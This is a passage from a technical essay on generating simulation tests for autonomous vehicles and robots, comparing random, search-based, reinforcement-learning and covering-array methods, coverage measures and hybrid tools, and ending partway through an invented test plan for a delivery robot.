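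Model-based generation can count as pseudo-random, as in Tahir and Alexander's list, if the program takes random paths through the formal model. If the program instead looks for a path to a chosen state, it counts as search-based, but it searches the model, not the results of earlier tests. The knowledge an engineer has put into the model distinguishes this method.

Model predictive control is harder still to place. Franco-Vivo's pedestrian has position $P(t)$, the car has position $C(t)$, and at each step the agent looks for the path that minimises

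$$w_1\int_0^T \lVert P(t)-C(t)\rVert\,dt \;+\; w_2\int_0^T \mathbb{1}[P(t)\in \text{road}]\,dt \;+\; w_3\,(\text{number of changes of direction}).$$

Here $T$ is how far ahead the agent plans, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 while the pedestrian is on the road and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w$ balance the terms. The distance term draws the pedestrian towards the car. The other terms penalise loitering in the road and zigzagging, which probably explains why this agent behaved most naturally. The agent optimises a score, as search does, and acts during the run, as a reinforcement-learning agent does. But it learns nothing from one test to the next, and it needs a prediction of how the car will move.

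Some tools combine families so closely that a single label would be misleading. For example, Shrinah and colleagues used a random generator with a trained filter for drone tests. They suspect that the generator's strict rules limited the variety of flight paths more than the filter did, but confirming this would require a comparison with a generator that has no such rules.

Language models add knowledge of roads, traffic and accidents, learned from text, that none of the four families uses. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used two of them to generate highway scenarios in CARLA. For every ten-second step, a scenario gives each of two other cars a speed and one of eight positions around the car under test. A small "student" model writes ten scenarios at a time, using the results of the last ten. When progress stalls, a stronger "teacher" model writes a line of advice for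 the student.

Ghazal and colleagues compared this with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, and ChatScene, a language-model generator that gets no results back. The car under test used CARLA's built-in autopilot. On average, 91% of the new tool's scenarios ended in a collision, against 79% for PAFOT and 64% for ChatScene. But PAFOT caused more collisions per simulated hour than the new tool, 179 against 136. PAFOT's rate also varied much more between runs, perhaps because in some of them it learned to place a car right beside the one under test.

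The experiment provides little evidence that the teacher helped. At the higher of two speed settings, scenarios written with its advice made up 78% of all scenarios and produced 77% of the collisions. Their collision rate was 90.8%, slightly lower than the 92.6% for the student alone. This is not a clean test, because the teacher stepped in only when the search was going badly.

Many of the collisions may also be of little use to an engineer. Ghazal and colleagues called a collision avoidable if, in the last two seconds, the car had room to swerve or enough distance to stop. By this rough rule, 80% were avoidable when the car drove at about 48 miles an hour, but only 40% at 60.

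This tool's feedback loop makes it in effect a search, in which a language model replaces mutation and crossover. ChatScene is closer to random generation, except that its scenarios reflect a language model's estimate of what is plausible. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* describes another mixture, in which a reinforcement-learning agent learns which prompts lead a language model to produce rare events. It also lists drawbacks of generative methods, including poor reproducibility, results that are hard to interpret and dependence on proprietary models. A tester can save the scenarios and rerun them, but may not be able to regenerate them once a company changes or withdraws its model.

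### What makes a comparison fair

Every method in a comparison should have the same test budget, including training, tuning and any simulations used to build a surrogate. The result can also depend on how the budget is measured. In the experiment by Ghazal and colleagues, the language models did better when the budget was a number of tests, but the genetic algorithm did better when it was simulated time. Neither measure includes the language models' response time, and counting it could increase the genetic algorithm's lead.

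A fair comparison also requires the methods to use the same checker. MORLOT's advantage over random generation disappeared when Giamattei and colleagues let both use the simulator's collision sensors. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) applied one definition of a valid failure to random actions, a genetic algorithm, reinforcement learning and combinations of them, on a simple two-dimensional highway with one other car. With equal budgets, training an agent and then using a genetic algorithm to vary the starting conditions found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone.

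A collision is valid in that study only if the other car kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. If both cars travel at speed $v$, the safe distance is $0.2v + 5$ metres, which is 11 metres at 30 metres a second. Most drivers would consider that far too close, although a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes as hard as the other car could avoid a crash. The same check applies to every method, but a stricter distance would remove some failures and might change the size of the advantage.

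Repeating the whole experiment with new seeds shows how much a method's results depend on chance. Repeating individual tests shows whether their failures recur, which is how Li found that the genetic algorithm's best sequence was unremarkable. Experiments with covering arrays also need repeating, because a tool can build many different arrays of the same strength.

Finally, the methods need a common coverage measure, preferably one that none of them optimises directly. A pairwise array is built to cover every pair, so it always scores 100% on pair coverage, while in the emergency-braking study random generation averaged 80% and the genetic algorithm about 75%. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, suggest that metrics that capture every approach under test may be preferable to metrics designed for one class of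 algorithm.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as it did in the road-generation competitions. Sorokin (2024) compared two multi-objective search algorithms with random generation on an automated valet parking system and a program that recognises handwritten digits. Neither algorithm did better than random generation at covering the whole region of inputs that cause failures. Such algorithms look for the best trade-offs between scores, which may occupy only a small part of that region.

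## Why no single method covers a whole autonomous system

Researchers who test robots often argue that no single method can cover a whole autonomous system, so testers need several. Franco-Vivo repeats this view after listing the four families and attributes it to a 2021 book chapter by Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol. In the abstract of a talk with almost the same title as the chapter, *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Eder writes that "no single technique is adequate to cover a whole system in practice".

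Eder covers a wider range of techniques than the four families. The talk combines mathematical proof, checks on the design and simulation-based tests. In one example, researchers reimplemented buggy robot navigation programs in SPARK, a programming language for safety-critical systems, and an automatic prover settled 97% of the statements that needed proof. The University of Bristol's *Verification & Validation* page adds field testing. Support for Eder's claim doesn't necessarily support Franco-Vivo's, because a tester could accept that proof, simulation and field tests are all necessary and still use only one program to generate the simulated tests.

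Other specialists agree with Eder. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) makes the same point about robots that work with people, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. The argument behind the claim has four premises:

1. The layers of an autonomous system need different coverage measures.
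2. Each family of generators works from a description of the tests, and misses faults that the description leaves out.
3. Any test budget is tiny compared with the number of possible inputs.
4. Full coverage by one measure does not show that the system has no faults.

The size of the input space and the limits of coverage are as much a problem for four methods as for one, so they show only that testing is never complete. The argument for combining methods has to be based on the differences between layers and between descriptions.

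### Flight software and neural networks

Aviation has the strictest code coverage rules. DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage of life-critical software, and this assurance is expensive. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, puts verification at 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software.

Kuhn also points out that engineers can't use this measure for neural networks. In a typical network, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The same few lines of code run for every image, whether it shows a pedestrian or an empty road. Even if a programmer writes the last step as an "if", processing a single image will normally run both branches thousands of times. What the network has learned about pedestrians is in its weights, which contain no decisions to cover.

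In the *DeepXplore* (2017) experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in each network but never activated more than 34% of its neurons, and at most 1.5% in networks that classify photographs. *DeepXplore* therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after coverage is complete. The coverage results differ from those in *DeepXplore*, probably because the networks and thresholds were different, but a measure that depends so heavily on these choices is hard to use as a target. Kuhn and NIST (2022) prefer combination coverage.

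DO-178C creates another obstacle by requiring engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that they cannot do this for a trained network, because nobody wrote its weights to meet a particular requirement. The paper adds that some networks give different outputs for the same input. This is true of language models that sample their answers, but a fixed pedestrian detector normally gives the same output each time.

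Code coverage can also be a poor guide to software with no learned parts. *DriveFuzz* (2022) measured code coverage while fuzzing the Autoware driving system for six hours. Coverage quickly levelled off at about 32%, but the car went on to drive through new parts of the map, collide with things and break speed limits. Some of the unexecuted code, such as the graphical interface and unused controllers, had nothing to do with driving. The paper attributes the rest of the mismatch to Autoware's design, in which behaviour depends mainly on the data that components send each other.

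Engineers also have fewer techniques for some layers than for others. In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020), they can use formal methods and simulation-based testing on a robot's planner and decision-making agent, but only ordinary testing on its detection component.

The layers therefore need different measures, but they may not need different generators. A tester could generate 1,000 random drives and score them three times, for branches in the braking code, pairs of weather conditions for perception, and situations for the whole car. The need for different measures supports Hawkins and Alexander's warning against relying on a single coverage criterion. It supports using several generators only where one generator raises some measures with much less effort than other generators do, as happened with the satellite software at Delft.

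### A fault that each family would miss

The invented road can supply a fault for each family. The tester in each row has made a reasonable choice.

| Family | The tester's description | The fault | Why the tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random | A distribution of pedestrians between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall | The car does not detect small children | A small child has zero probability, however many tests run |
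| Search-based | A fitness function that rewards a short distance between car and pedestrian | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind hits it | Tests with no pedestrian nearby score badly, so the search drops them |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for stepping out 12 to 21 metres ahead, which ends the test | The car stops, then drives off before the pedestrian has left the lane | The test ends before the fault can appear |
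| Covering array | Three factors: day or night, dry or wet road, clean or dirty camera | A low sun behind the pedestrian blinds the camera | Every daytime test uses the simulator's default sun |

The tester could fix all four descriptions by including shorter pedestrians, scoring sudden braking, letting the test continue and adding the sun's height as a factor. The examples therefore show gaps in particular descriptions, not faults that a family of methods can never find. But a tester who already suspected the plastic bag could write that test directly. For faults nobody suspects, the important question is whether different descriptions have different gaps.

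Combining methods helps a great deal if they tend to find different faults. Suppose that each test from method A has a 1% chance of finding fault X and no chance of finding fault Y, and that for method B the chances are reversed. A thousand tests from A will almost certainly find X but will never find Y. Five hundred tests from each method have a 98.7% chance of finding both. The second 500 tests from A would have added very little, because A has probably found X by then. The emergency-braking experiment by Klück and colleagues fits this pattern, because the genetic algorithm found more failures than the pairwise array but fewer types of crash.

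The benefit of combining methods shrinks if they share the same gaps, as four generators can when they all use one list of parameters. If two methods each miss a fault 20% of the time, independently of each other, both miss it 4% of the time. If they use the same incomplete list of parameters, and the omission causes every miss, both miss it 20% of the time. On this point, Hawkins and Alexander cite the Knight-Leveson experiment, in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

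### Twenty factors with five levels each

Twenty factors with five levels each have

$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625 \approx 9.5 \times 10^{13}$$

combinations. At five minutes per simulation, 1,000 machines would need about 907,000 years to run them all. They could run a million tests in three and a half days, but that is only one combination in 95 million.

The raw count may overstate the problem. If every failure depends on at most six factors, as in the fault studies behind covering arrays, tests only have to cover every six-way combination. The probability argument for covering arrays shows that about 316,000 tests are enough, which 1,000 machines could run in 26 hours. This works if the list includes every important factor and one test can stand for all others with the same six factor levels. Both assumptions are doubtful for learned perception and moving traffic, but the example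 shows that a huge input space alone does not rule out using a single method.

It is also a weak argument for using several methods to say that no single method can cover the whole system. Four generators that share a million runs can try at most a million combinations, so they can do better than one generator with the same number of runs only by producing more useful tests.

### Does higher coverage mean finding more faults?

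Each item on a coverage list stands for many possible tests, so a fault can remain after every item has passed. The evidence is less clear on how closely coverage is related to finding faults.

Afzal (2021), in *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems*, studied this on TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that drives between waypoints in a simulator. Afzal wrote 16 tests and ran each 20 times on the original navigation software, then eight times on 200 mutants, copies of the software that each contained one small deliberate error. A test detected a mutant if a run ended abnormally, if the robot hit an obstacle when the original never had, or if its navigation errors differed significantly from the original's.

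| Coverage of a test | Correlation with mutants detected |
|---|---|
| Lines, average of 20 runs | 0.29 |
| Branches, average of 20 runs | 0.33 |
| Lines reached in at least one run | 0.66 |
| Branches reached in at least one run | 0.59 |

The two correlations for average coverage were not statistically significant, and Afzal concluded that coverage is generally a poor indicator of test quality for robots. One reason is that a robot's control loop repeats many times a second and soon executes most of the program. Average coverage ranged only from 1,442 to 1,496 lines across the tests, so there was little variation to correlate. Faulty code can also run without causing visible misbehaviour.

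The experiment had only 16 tests, so a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to count as significant, and a moderate but useful link could easily go unnoticed. The detection rule also makes two statistical comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a test could "detect" up to about 20 of 200 harmless mutants by luck, compared with the 36 to 80 mutants the tests detected.

Correlations were higher for code reached in at least one run, which suggests that testers should combine coverage over repeated runs. But variation in a robot's behaviour between runs may explain part of this result, because it increases the total code reached and can also make a mutant look different from the original.

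Studies of ordinary software also disagree about how closely coverage is related to fault detection. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) summarises early work in which fault detection was more closely related to coverage than to the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes later found a much weaker link when they compared test suites of the same size. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, so size alone can produce a correlation. But *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes a 2015 study that found a significant link between coverage and the detection of real bugs.

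A recent replication may explain some of the disagreement. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Coverage helped to identify which models wrote tests that would catch the bug when the models worked from the corrected code, but it was unreliable when they worked from the buggy code. This is probably because a model can mistake the bug for intended behaviour and write a test that expects it.

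Like the models with the buggy code, testers of an autonomous system don't know whether the software is correct. The testers have an advantage over the models if their checkers come from the requirements instead of the code.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), the correlation between line coverage and the share of mutants detected was only 0.11. Nearly all the suites had close to 100% line coverage, so coverage could hardly distinguish good suites from bad ones. Testers can still use a low score to decide where to look, since a test can't detect a fault in code that it never runs, but a high score is much less informative.

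For neural networks, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults found and concluded that the measures were not good indicators of faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed NLC, a measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. It reported that NLC was related to a test suite's ability to reveal faults.

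Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute this and question whether NLC measures coverage at all. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the suite still contains the first two tests. NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest.

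Kim and colleagues also object to how the inventors of NLC evaluated it. The inventors assumed that a set of slightly altered images was weaker than the original test images, because the alterations did not change the network's answers. When Kim and colleagues ran both sets on 101 mutated networks, the altered images detected 46 mutants and the originals 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse.

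*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that nobody knows the total number of failures, so the number found doesn't show how many remain. Testers therefore can't use a failure count in place of a coverage measure.

### Test suites that guarantee detection

Some test suites are guaranteed to find every fault of a certain kind. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) calls a suite complete if, under stated assumptions, every correct program passes all its tests and every faulty program fails at least one. Its example is a driverless freight train's controller, which chooses between accelerating, coasting and braking.

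They first divide the inputs into 28 classes that the controller should treat alike. In one class, the power is on, the track is clear, the destination is far away, the position reading is reliable and the train is going too fast. They then reduce the model of the controller to a finite state machine with six states. For each state and input class, the machine specifies an output and the next state.

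A faulty controller either gives a wrong output or moves to a wrong state. A test exposes a wrong output immediately. To expose a wrong state, the test must apply another input that produces different outputs in the right and wrong states. In this machine, a test can reach any state in at most two steps, try an input in the third and check the resulting state in the fourth. There are $28^4 = 614{,}656$ possible four-step sequences, but an established algorithm called the H-method needs only about 600 tests. Engineers then replace each input class with concrete values.

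The guarantee holds if the real program has no more states than the model and uses the same branching conditions. Engineers can check both by analysing the source code without running it. If they can't rule out extra states, each additional state can multiply the size of the test suite by up to 28. The model also has to be correct, because the tests check the program against the model and not against the railway's requirements.

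Complete suites can cover some components very well, but Eder and colleagues advise against using them for a whole system. In one of their tests, the train is far from its destination in the first step and close to it in the second, without having travelled there. The controller must cope with such a reading, which a faulty sensor could produce, but the test doesn't resemble a journey. It also ends while the train is accelerating. Eder and colleagues therefore add tests of complete journeys, some in simulation and some on the real train.

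The guarantee doesn't cover perception either. One of the model's inputs is 1 if the sensor detects an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A complete test suite can prove that the controller brakes when this input is 1, but not that the sensor will detect a tree on the track.

### Hybrids, faster simulators and end-to-end systems

An engineer could build one tool that draws random tests, generates new tests from the best ones, trains an agent and adds tests for missing pairs of factor values. If this tool counts as a single method, the claim that no single method covers a whole system is false by definition, but this makes little practical difference. The engineer still needs a distribution, a fitness function, a reward and a list of factors, so the work and the possible mistakes are the same as with four separate methods.

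A more serious objection is that with enough computing power, even random generation might be sufficient. If simulations became a million times faster, 1,000 machines could run all $5^{20}$ combinations in under a year. But nine more factors with five levels each would multiply the number of combinations by nearly two million and cancel the gain. Faster simulation also doesn't help with faults the simulator cannot reproduce. Afzal studied past bugs in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and found that more than half could appear in a simple simulator. About 10% required environmental conditions the simulator did not provide, and 4% appeared only on physical hardware.

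The premise about layers is weaker for end-to-end driving systems, which have no separate modules to cover. This simplifies the choice of coverage measure, since input combinations might seem enough, but it makes testing harder because engineers have no intermediate results to inspect and no small state machine for which to build a complete test suite. A tester's distribution, reward or list of factors also has gaps regardless of how many modules the car contains.

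### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, may seem to settle the question in favour of using several methods. They prove that no optimisation algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose there are finitely many tests and possible scores, and let $f$ be a function that gives each test its score. For any two algorithms $A$ and $B$ that never repeat a test,

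$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, A) = \sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, B),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the scores of the first $m$ tests and the sum includes every possible $f$.

For example, three tests that can each pass or fail have eight possible patterns of results. Algorithm A runs tests 1 and 2. Algorithm B runs test 1, then test 2 if test 1 failed or test 3 if it passed. Each algorithm finds a failure in six of the eight patterns, so using the first result to choose the second test gives no advantage.

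In real systems, some patterns of failure are more likely than others. Suppose the tests use light, medium and heavy fog, and the result for medium fog always matches at least one of the other two. This rules out two patterns, pass-fail-pass and fail-pass-fail. Algorithm A now finds a failure in four of the remaining six patterns and algorithm B in five. Search-based testing relies on this kind of regularity when it assumes that a near miss is close to a collision. The theorems don't apply when these differences in likelihood favour one algorithm.

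The no-free-lunch theorems would not support combining methods even if they applied here. A program that switches between random generation, search and a trained agent is itself an algorithm, so its average performance over all problems would be no better than that of random generation alone. The case for combining methods depends on real systems, such as robots and cars, having several kinds of fault, each easier for a different method to find. Only experiments can test whether they do.

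### Problems that another generator cannot solve

A second generator can help when the weakness lies in the tests themselves. The ExoMars spacecraft that crashed on Mars in 2016, at a cost of about $350 million, may be an example. Afzal notes that engineers later reproduced the failure in simulation. Because the simulator could show the problem, different tests might have revealed it before launch.

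No test generator can make up for a faulty checker, such as the one that missed collisions in the MORLOT experiment. Adding methods could even create false confidence, because thousands of varied tests without a recorded failure look like strong evidence of safety.

An inaccurate simulator causes similar trouble. If simulated tyres grip a wet road as well as a dry one, tests from all four families will show the car stopping in time. The simulator can also produce failures that would never happen on a real road. *WM-Cov*, which deals with simulators that use a learned model of the world, therefore includes a category for whether a run is valid as test evidence. This helps testers set aside invalid runs, but someone still has to compare the simulator with reality.

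The hardest hazards to test for are those that nobody has listed. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after wrong readings from a sensor led to dives that the pilots had not commanded. According to Afzal's account of a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the tests for the safety assessment had not properly simulated the failures that could lead to such a dive. Engineers would have had to include that sensor failure as a factor in a covering array, or in the distribution of a random generator, for either method to test it. They have to find such hazards by other means, such as analysing what happens when each sensor fails, studying accident reports and testing the physical system.

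## Combining the methods in practice

Test teams usually start with broad random tests, then add constraints so that more tests get past the early steps of a task. Targeted tests for the remaining coverage holes come last because they take the most preparation. The longer Bristol study of the handover robot followed this order and measured what each stage added.

### From random tests to the last coverage holes

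Araiza-Illan and colleagues wrote 11 monitors for the robot's requirements. They first ran 100 unconstrained tests, with the simulated person's actions chosen uniformly at random. In the next 100 tests, a constraint made the person activate the robot. Finally, they built a formal model of the person and the robot's program. They used a model checker, which searches a model for a path to a chosen outcome, to generate four tests aimed at the first four requirements.

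The table gives the number of tests that triggered six of the monitors. The other five started in at least 96% of the tests at every stage.

| Requirement | Unconstrained, 100 tests | Constrained, 100 tests | Model-based, 4 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if the person is ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | 30 | 94 | 2 |
| Decide within the time limit | 30 | 94 | 4 |
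| Do not close the gripper near the person's hand | 46 | 100 | 4 |
| Do not collide with itself at high speed | 14 | 22 | 2 |
| Stay below 250 mm a second in any collision with the person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitors triggered at least once, of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The constraint tripled the number of tests that checked two of the requirements, but it did not close either of the two coverage holes. Once activated, the robot releases the object only if the person also gets gaze, pressure and location right at the same time. The four model-based tests triggered every monitor. In one of them, the robot's hand hit the person at more than 250 millimetres a second, although the group had not aimed any test at the requirement covering such contact.

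The random tests were still useful. In every test, at every stage, the robot's hand exceeded 250 millimetres a second at some point, so the first random test would have exposed this fault before anyone spent time on a model. The robot also closed its gripper too near the person's hand in two of the 46 random tests that checked for this, and in none of the 104 others. The difference could be luck, since two failures spread at random over all 150 tests would both fall among the random ones about 9% of the time. But random actions also exposed this fault most often in the group's later table-assembly study, where there were more failures to compare.

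For cross-product and code coverage, Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared only unconstrained random tests and model-based tests. A new batch of 100 random tests reached 7 of the 20 pairs of human and robot behaviour that a correct program allows. They then used the model checker to find paths to the missing pairs and ran each path with 20 different draws of values. These 160 tests raised the total to 15 pairs. Another 180 tests, with shorter time limits, added the last five, all of which involved the robot timing out. Only the model-based tests ran the code that releases the object.

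More random tests would eventually have reached that code, but the results suggest a long wait. In 25 of the 100 random tests, the robot kept hold after all three readings were wrong. Only gaze was right in four tests, only pressure in two and only location in two. If the readings are independent, all three should be right in about

$$0.25 \times \frac{4}{25} \times \frac{2}{25} \times \frac{2}{25} \approx 0.00026$$

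of random tests, or one in 3,900. A 95% chance of seeing one release would then take nearly 12,000 tests. This is a very rough estimate, since it depends on eight tests, but one model-based sequence produced 17 releases in 20 runs. Against this saving, the team has to count the work of building the model by hand.

### Sim-ATAV: covering arrays, then falsification

In the Bristol study, engineers decided when to switch methods. Hybrid tools switch automatically and pass results from one method to the next. Sim-ATAV, a hybrid tool from Toyota and Arizona State University, uses a covering array for discrete factors, such as colours, and then falsification for continuous ones, such as speeds.

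Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, tried it on a simulated car on a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. A pedestrian steps out between two cars, crosses in front of the moving car and then turns back. A neural network detects objects in the camera image, and a simple controller brakes or steers. Each test has 13 discrete factors: the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. It also has three continuous ones, which are the starting positions of the car under test and one other car, and the pedestrian's speed. The tool works as follows:

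1. It divides each continuous factor into four levels. The 16 factors then have about 31 billion combinations but only 2,562 pairs of levels, and a covering array of 47 tests includes every pair.
2. It runs these 47 tests and gives each a robustness score. Collisions were easy to produce with such a simple controller, so Tuncali and colleagues looked for scores near zero, which mean a near miss or a collision at very low speed.
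3. It takes the test with the score closest to zero, keeps the discrete factors fixed and varies the three continuous values by simulated annealing. This method makes random changes and keeps the improvements, but occasionally accepts a worse test so that it does not get stuck.
4. After 50 simulations, it moves to the next best of the 47 tests, and it continues until it has used 200 simulations in all.

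Tuncali and colleagues compared this hybrid with two simpler methods, running each 20 times with 200 simulations per run. The hybrid came closest to zero on average. A version that used the same array but sampled the continuous values at random came second, and random sampling of all 16 factors came last.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of the array, because no run used simulated annealing to search all 16 factors without the array. Even the version with random sampling used the scores of the 47 tests to choose its starting points, which is a simple kind of search. The array also used 47 of the 200 simulations. The remaining 153, at up to 50 per starting point, were enough to explore only about four of the 47 discrete settings closely.

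A second study, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019), used the tool to collect violations instead of near misses. A pedestrian again steps out beside a parked car. The array used 195 tests to cover three-way combinations of the four factors that seemed most critical (the car's speed, its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed and the model of the parked car) and to cover the remaining factors, mostly colours, in pairs. For each of three requirements, the search then ran 300 more simulations, starting from the passing tests that had come closest to failing.

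| Requirement | Violations in the 195 array tests | Violations added by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anything | 67 | 5 |
| Detect a visible object within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision shortly after a sensing error | 67 | 12 |

The covering array found violations in about a third of its tests and the search in at most 4%, but the search had a harder task because it started from tests the car had passed. For the first requirement, it started from seven passing tests and found five violations. A pass in a covering array is therefore weak evidence that the car would also pass at values between the chosen levels, at least when it only just passed the test.

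A violation of the third requirement always includes a collision, so it also violates the first. Since both counts are 67, the same tests must have violated both, and every collision in the array followed soon after a sensing error. Tuncali and colleagues treat this as a sign of a link, not proof that the error caused the crash. Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. When the pedestrian is directly in front of the car, the gap between them is 1.4 seconds, or 42 metres at the study's highest speed of 30 metres a second. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop from that speed, so it would have to react before the pedestrian reached its path.

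### An evolutionary search with a learned start

An evolutionary search normally begins with random tests, most of which are easy for the system under test. RIGAA, which came second in the 2023 road-generation competition, begins with harder tests generated by a reinforcement-learning agent. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, applied it to a lane-keeping car and a four-legged robot walking through mazes.

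The agent builds a road one segment at a time, choosing a straight, a left turn or a right turn, and then its length or angle. Training took 2.5 million steps, each with its own reward, so running a 30-second simulation for every reward would have taken over two years. Humeniuk and colleagues instead calculated the rewards using a few equations that model a simplified car trying to follow the road. The reward is higher the further this car strays, with a small bonus for lengths and angles the agent has not used before and a 50-point penalty for an invalid road.

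The trained agent then generates about 40% of the starting population, and a random generator creates the rest. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm evolves this population, running every test in the full simulator. It gives each road one score for how far the real driving program leaves its lane and another for how much the road differs from the best roads found so far.

The agent's roads were harder from the start, with an average of 66% of the car outside the lane at the worst moment of each drive, compared with 35% on random roads. Humeniuk and colleagues then ran three tools for two hours each, at least ten times. RIGAA found 25.7 failures per run, AmbieGen 20.6 and Frenetic 14.0, with no significant difference in how varied the failures were. AmbieGen used the same evolutionary algorithm as RIGAA but started from random roads, so comparing the two is an unusually direct test of how much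 starting with the agent's roads helps.

Starting the search from learned roads seems to help more by saving time than by uncovering worse failures. On the most extreme road in each run, almost the whole car left its lane, whether the search started from learned or random roads. Humeniuk and colleagues also varied the share of agent-written tests between 20% and 100% and found only small differences when they scored the results with the simplified models.

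The two hours do not include the time spent training the agent, so the extra failures justify that training only if the team uses the agent repeatedly. Reuse should be easier than with agents that learn from the system under test. RIGAA's agent is trained without the real driving program, so an update to that program does not make it out of date. For the same reason, the agent cannot learn that program's particular weaknesses, and the evolutionary search has to find them.

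### Practice in defence, driving, space and robotics

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a similar sequence for military systems. The guidebook is advisory, and its premise is that no single method produces enough evidence. Teams first run large batches of quick, simplified simulations on single components, such as a target detector and its camera. They use the results to find the conditions in which performance changes, then run slower, more realistic tests in those conditions. If the realistic tests give different results from the quick simulations, they correct the simulation and repeat the batch. They then add components and repeat the process until they are testing the whole vehicle, and finally several vehicles working together.

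Most of the four families have a place in this process, often under another name:

- Automatic domain randomization is pseudo-random generation, in which a program varies the simulated conditions. The Department of Defense warns that someone who knows the field must set realistic ranges.
- Automated boundary testing belongs with search. It looks for regions where a small change in conditions sharply changes the result, and it needs a sufficiently accurate simulation.
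- Design of experiments is the closest relative of covering arrays here. It forms part of a set of statistical methods that the department's regulations require.
- Adversarial testing probes repeatedly for weaknesses. A team could do this with an evolutionary algorithm or a trained agent.

The Department of Defense also recommends fuzzing with invalid inputs, and keeps code coverage separate from coverage of the conditions a vehicle may meet.

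The guidebook suggests that fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios. For 1,000 machines to finish one trillion in a year, each scenario could take only about 0.03 seconds, which is too short to simulate detailed camera images. The guidebook also notes that some autonomy software works properly only in real time. It advises teams to drop conditions in which the system is already known to succeed easily, but a simplified simulator can misjudge which conditions are easy, as the SimFusion experiment showed. It would be safer to include some of the apparently easy passes in the realistic tests.

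Car engineers often begin with scenarios that a safety body has defined. Tuncali and colleagues modelled their second crossing on tests by Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and used the covering array and the search to vary the details. Bosch instead started from gaps in its image data, and SwRI from the scenarios its engineers considered most important.

The BSI standard for automated vehicles and DO-178C for aviation software set coverage criteria. In JPL's satellite project, an assurance case and a hazard analysis came before the covering arrays. The Bristol group drew its requirements partly from safety standards for personal-care and industrial robots, including a speed limit of 250 millimetres a second. In these examples, the standards supplied a scenario, a limit or a coverage target, and the engineers chose the generators.

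### A test plan for a delivery robot

An invented example shows how a small team might divide the work. The team's robot delivers parcels along pavements at up to 1.5 metres a second and crosses side streets. The team has ten computers for two weeks, or 3,360 machine-hours. A full simulation takes five minutes, and a simplified one without camera images takes ten seconds.

| Layer | Method | Coverage measure | Machine-hours | Stopping rule |
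|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision program | Random commands, then paths from a formal model | 60 pairs of consecutive state changes | 10 | Every pair has occurred, or an engineer has shown that it is impossible |
| Perception | Three-way covering array, with ten random draws per row | 3,584 three-way combinations of conditions | 433 | Every row has had its ten draws |
| Planning around people | Evolutionary search, first in the simplified simulator | Situation grid of 200 cells | 445 | Two batches of 500 full simulations in a row add no new cell and no new kind of failure |
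| Encounters with people who react | A distance rule, then a trained agent if holes remain | The empty cells of the same grid | 350 | The holes are closed, or the hours run out |
| Whole robot | Random trips in the same proportions as real use | Requirements triggered, and a bound on the failure rate | 1,000 | 12,000 trips in a row without a serious failure |

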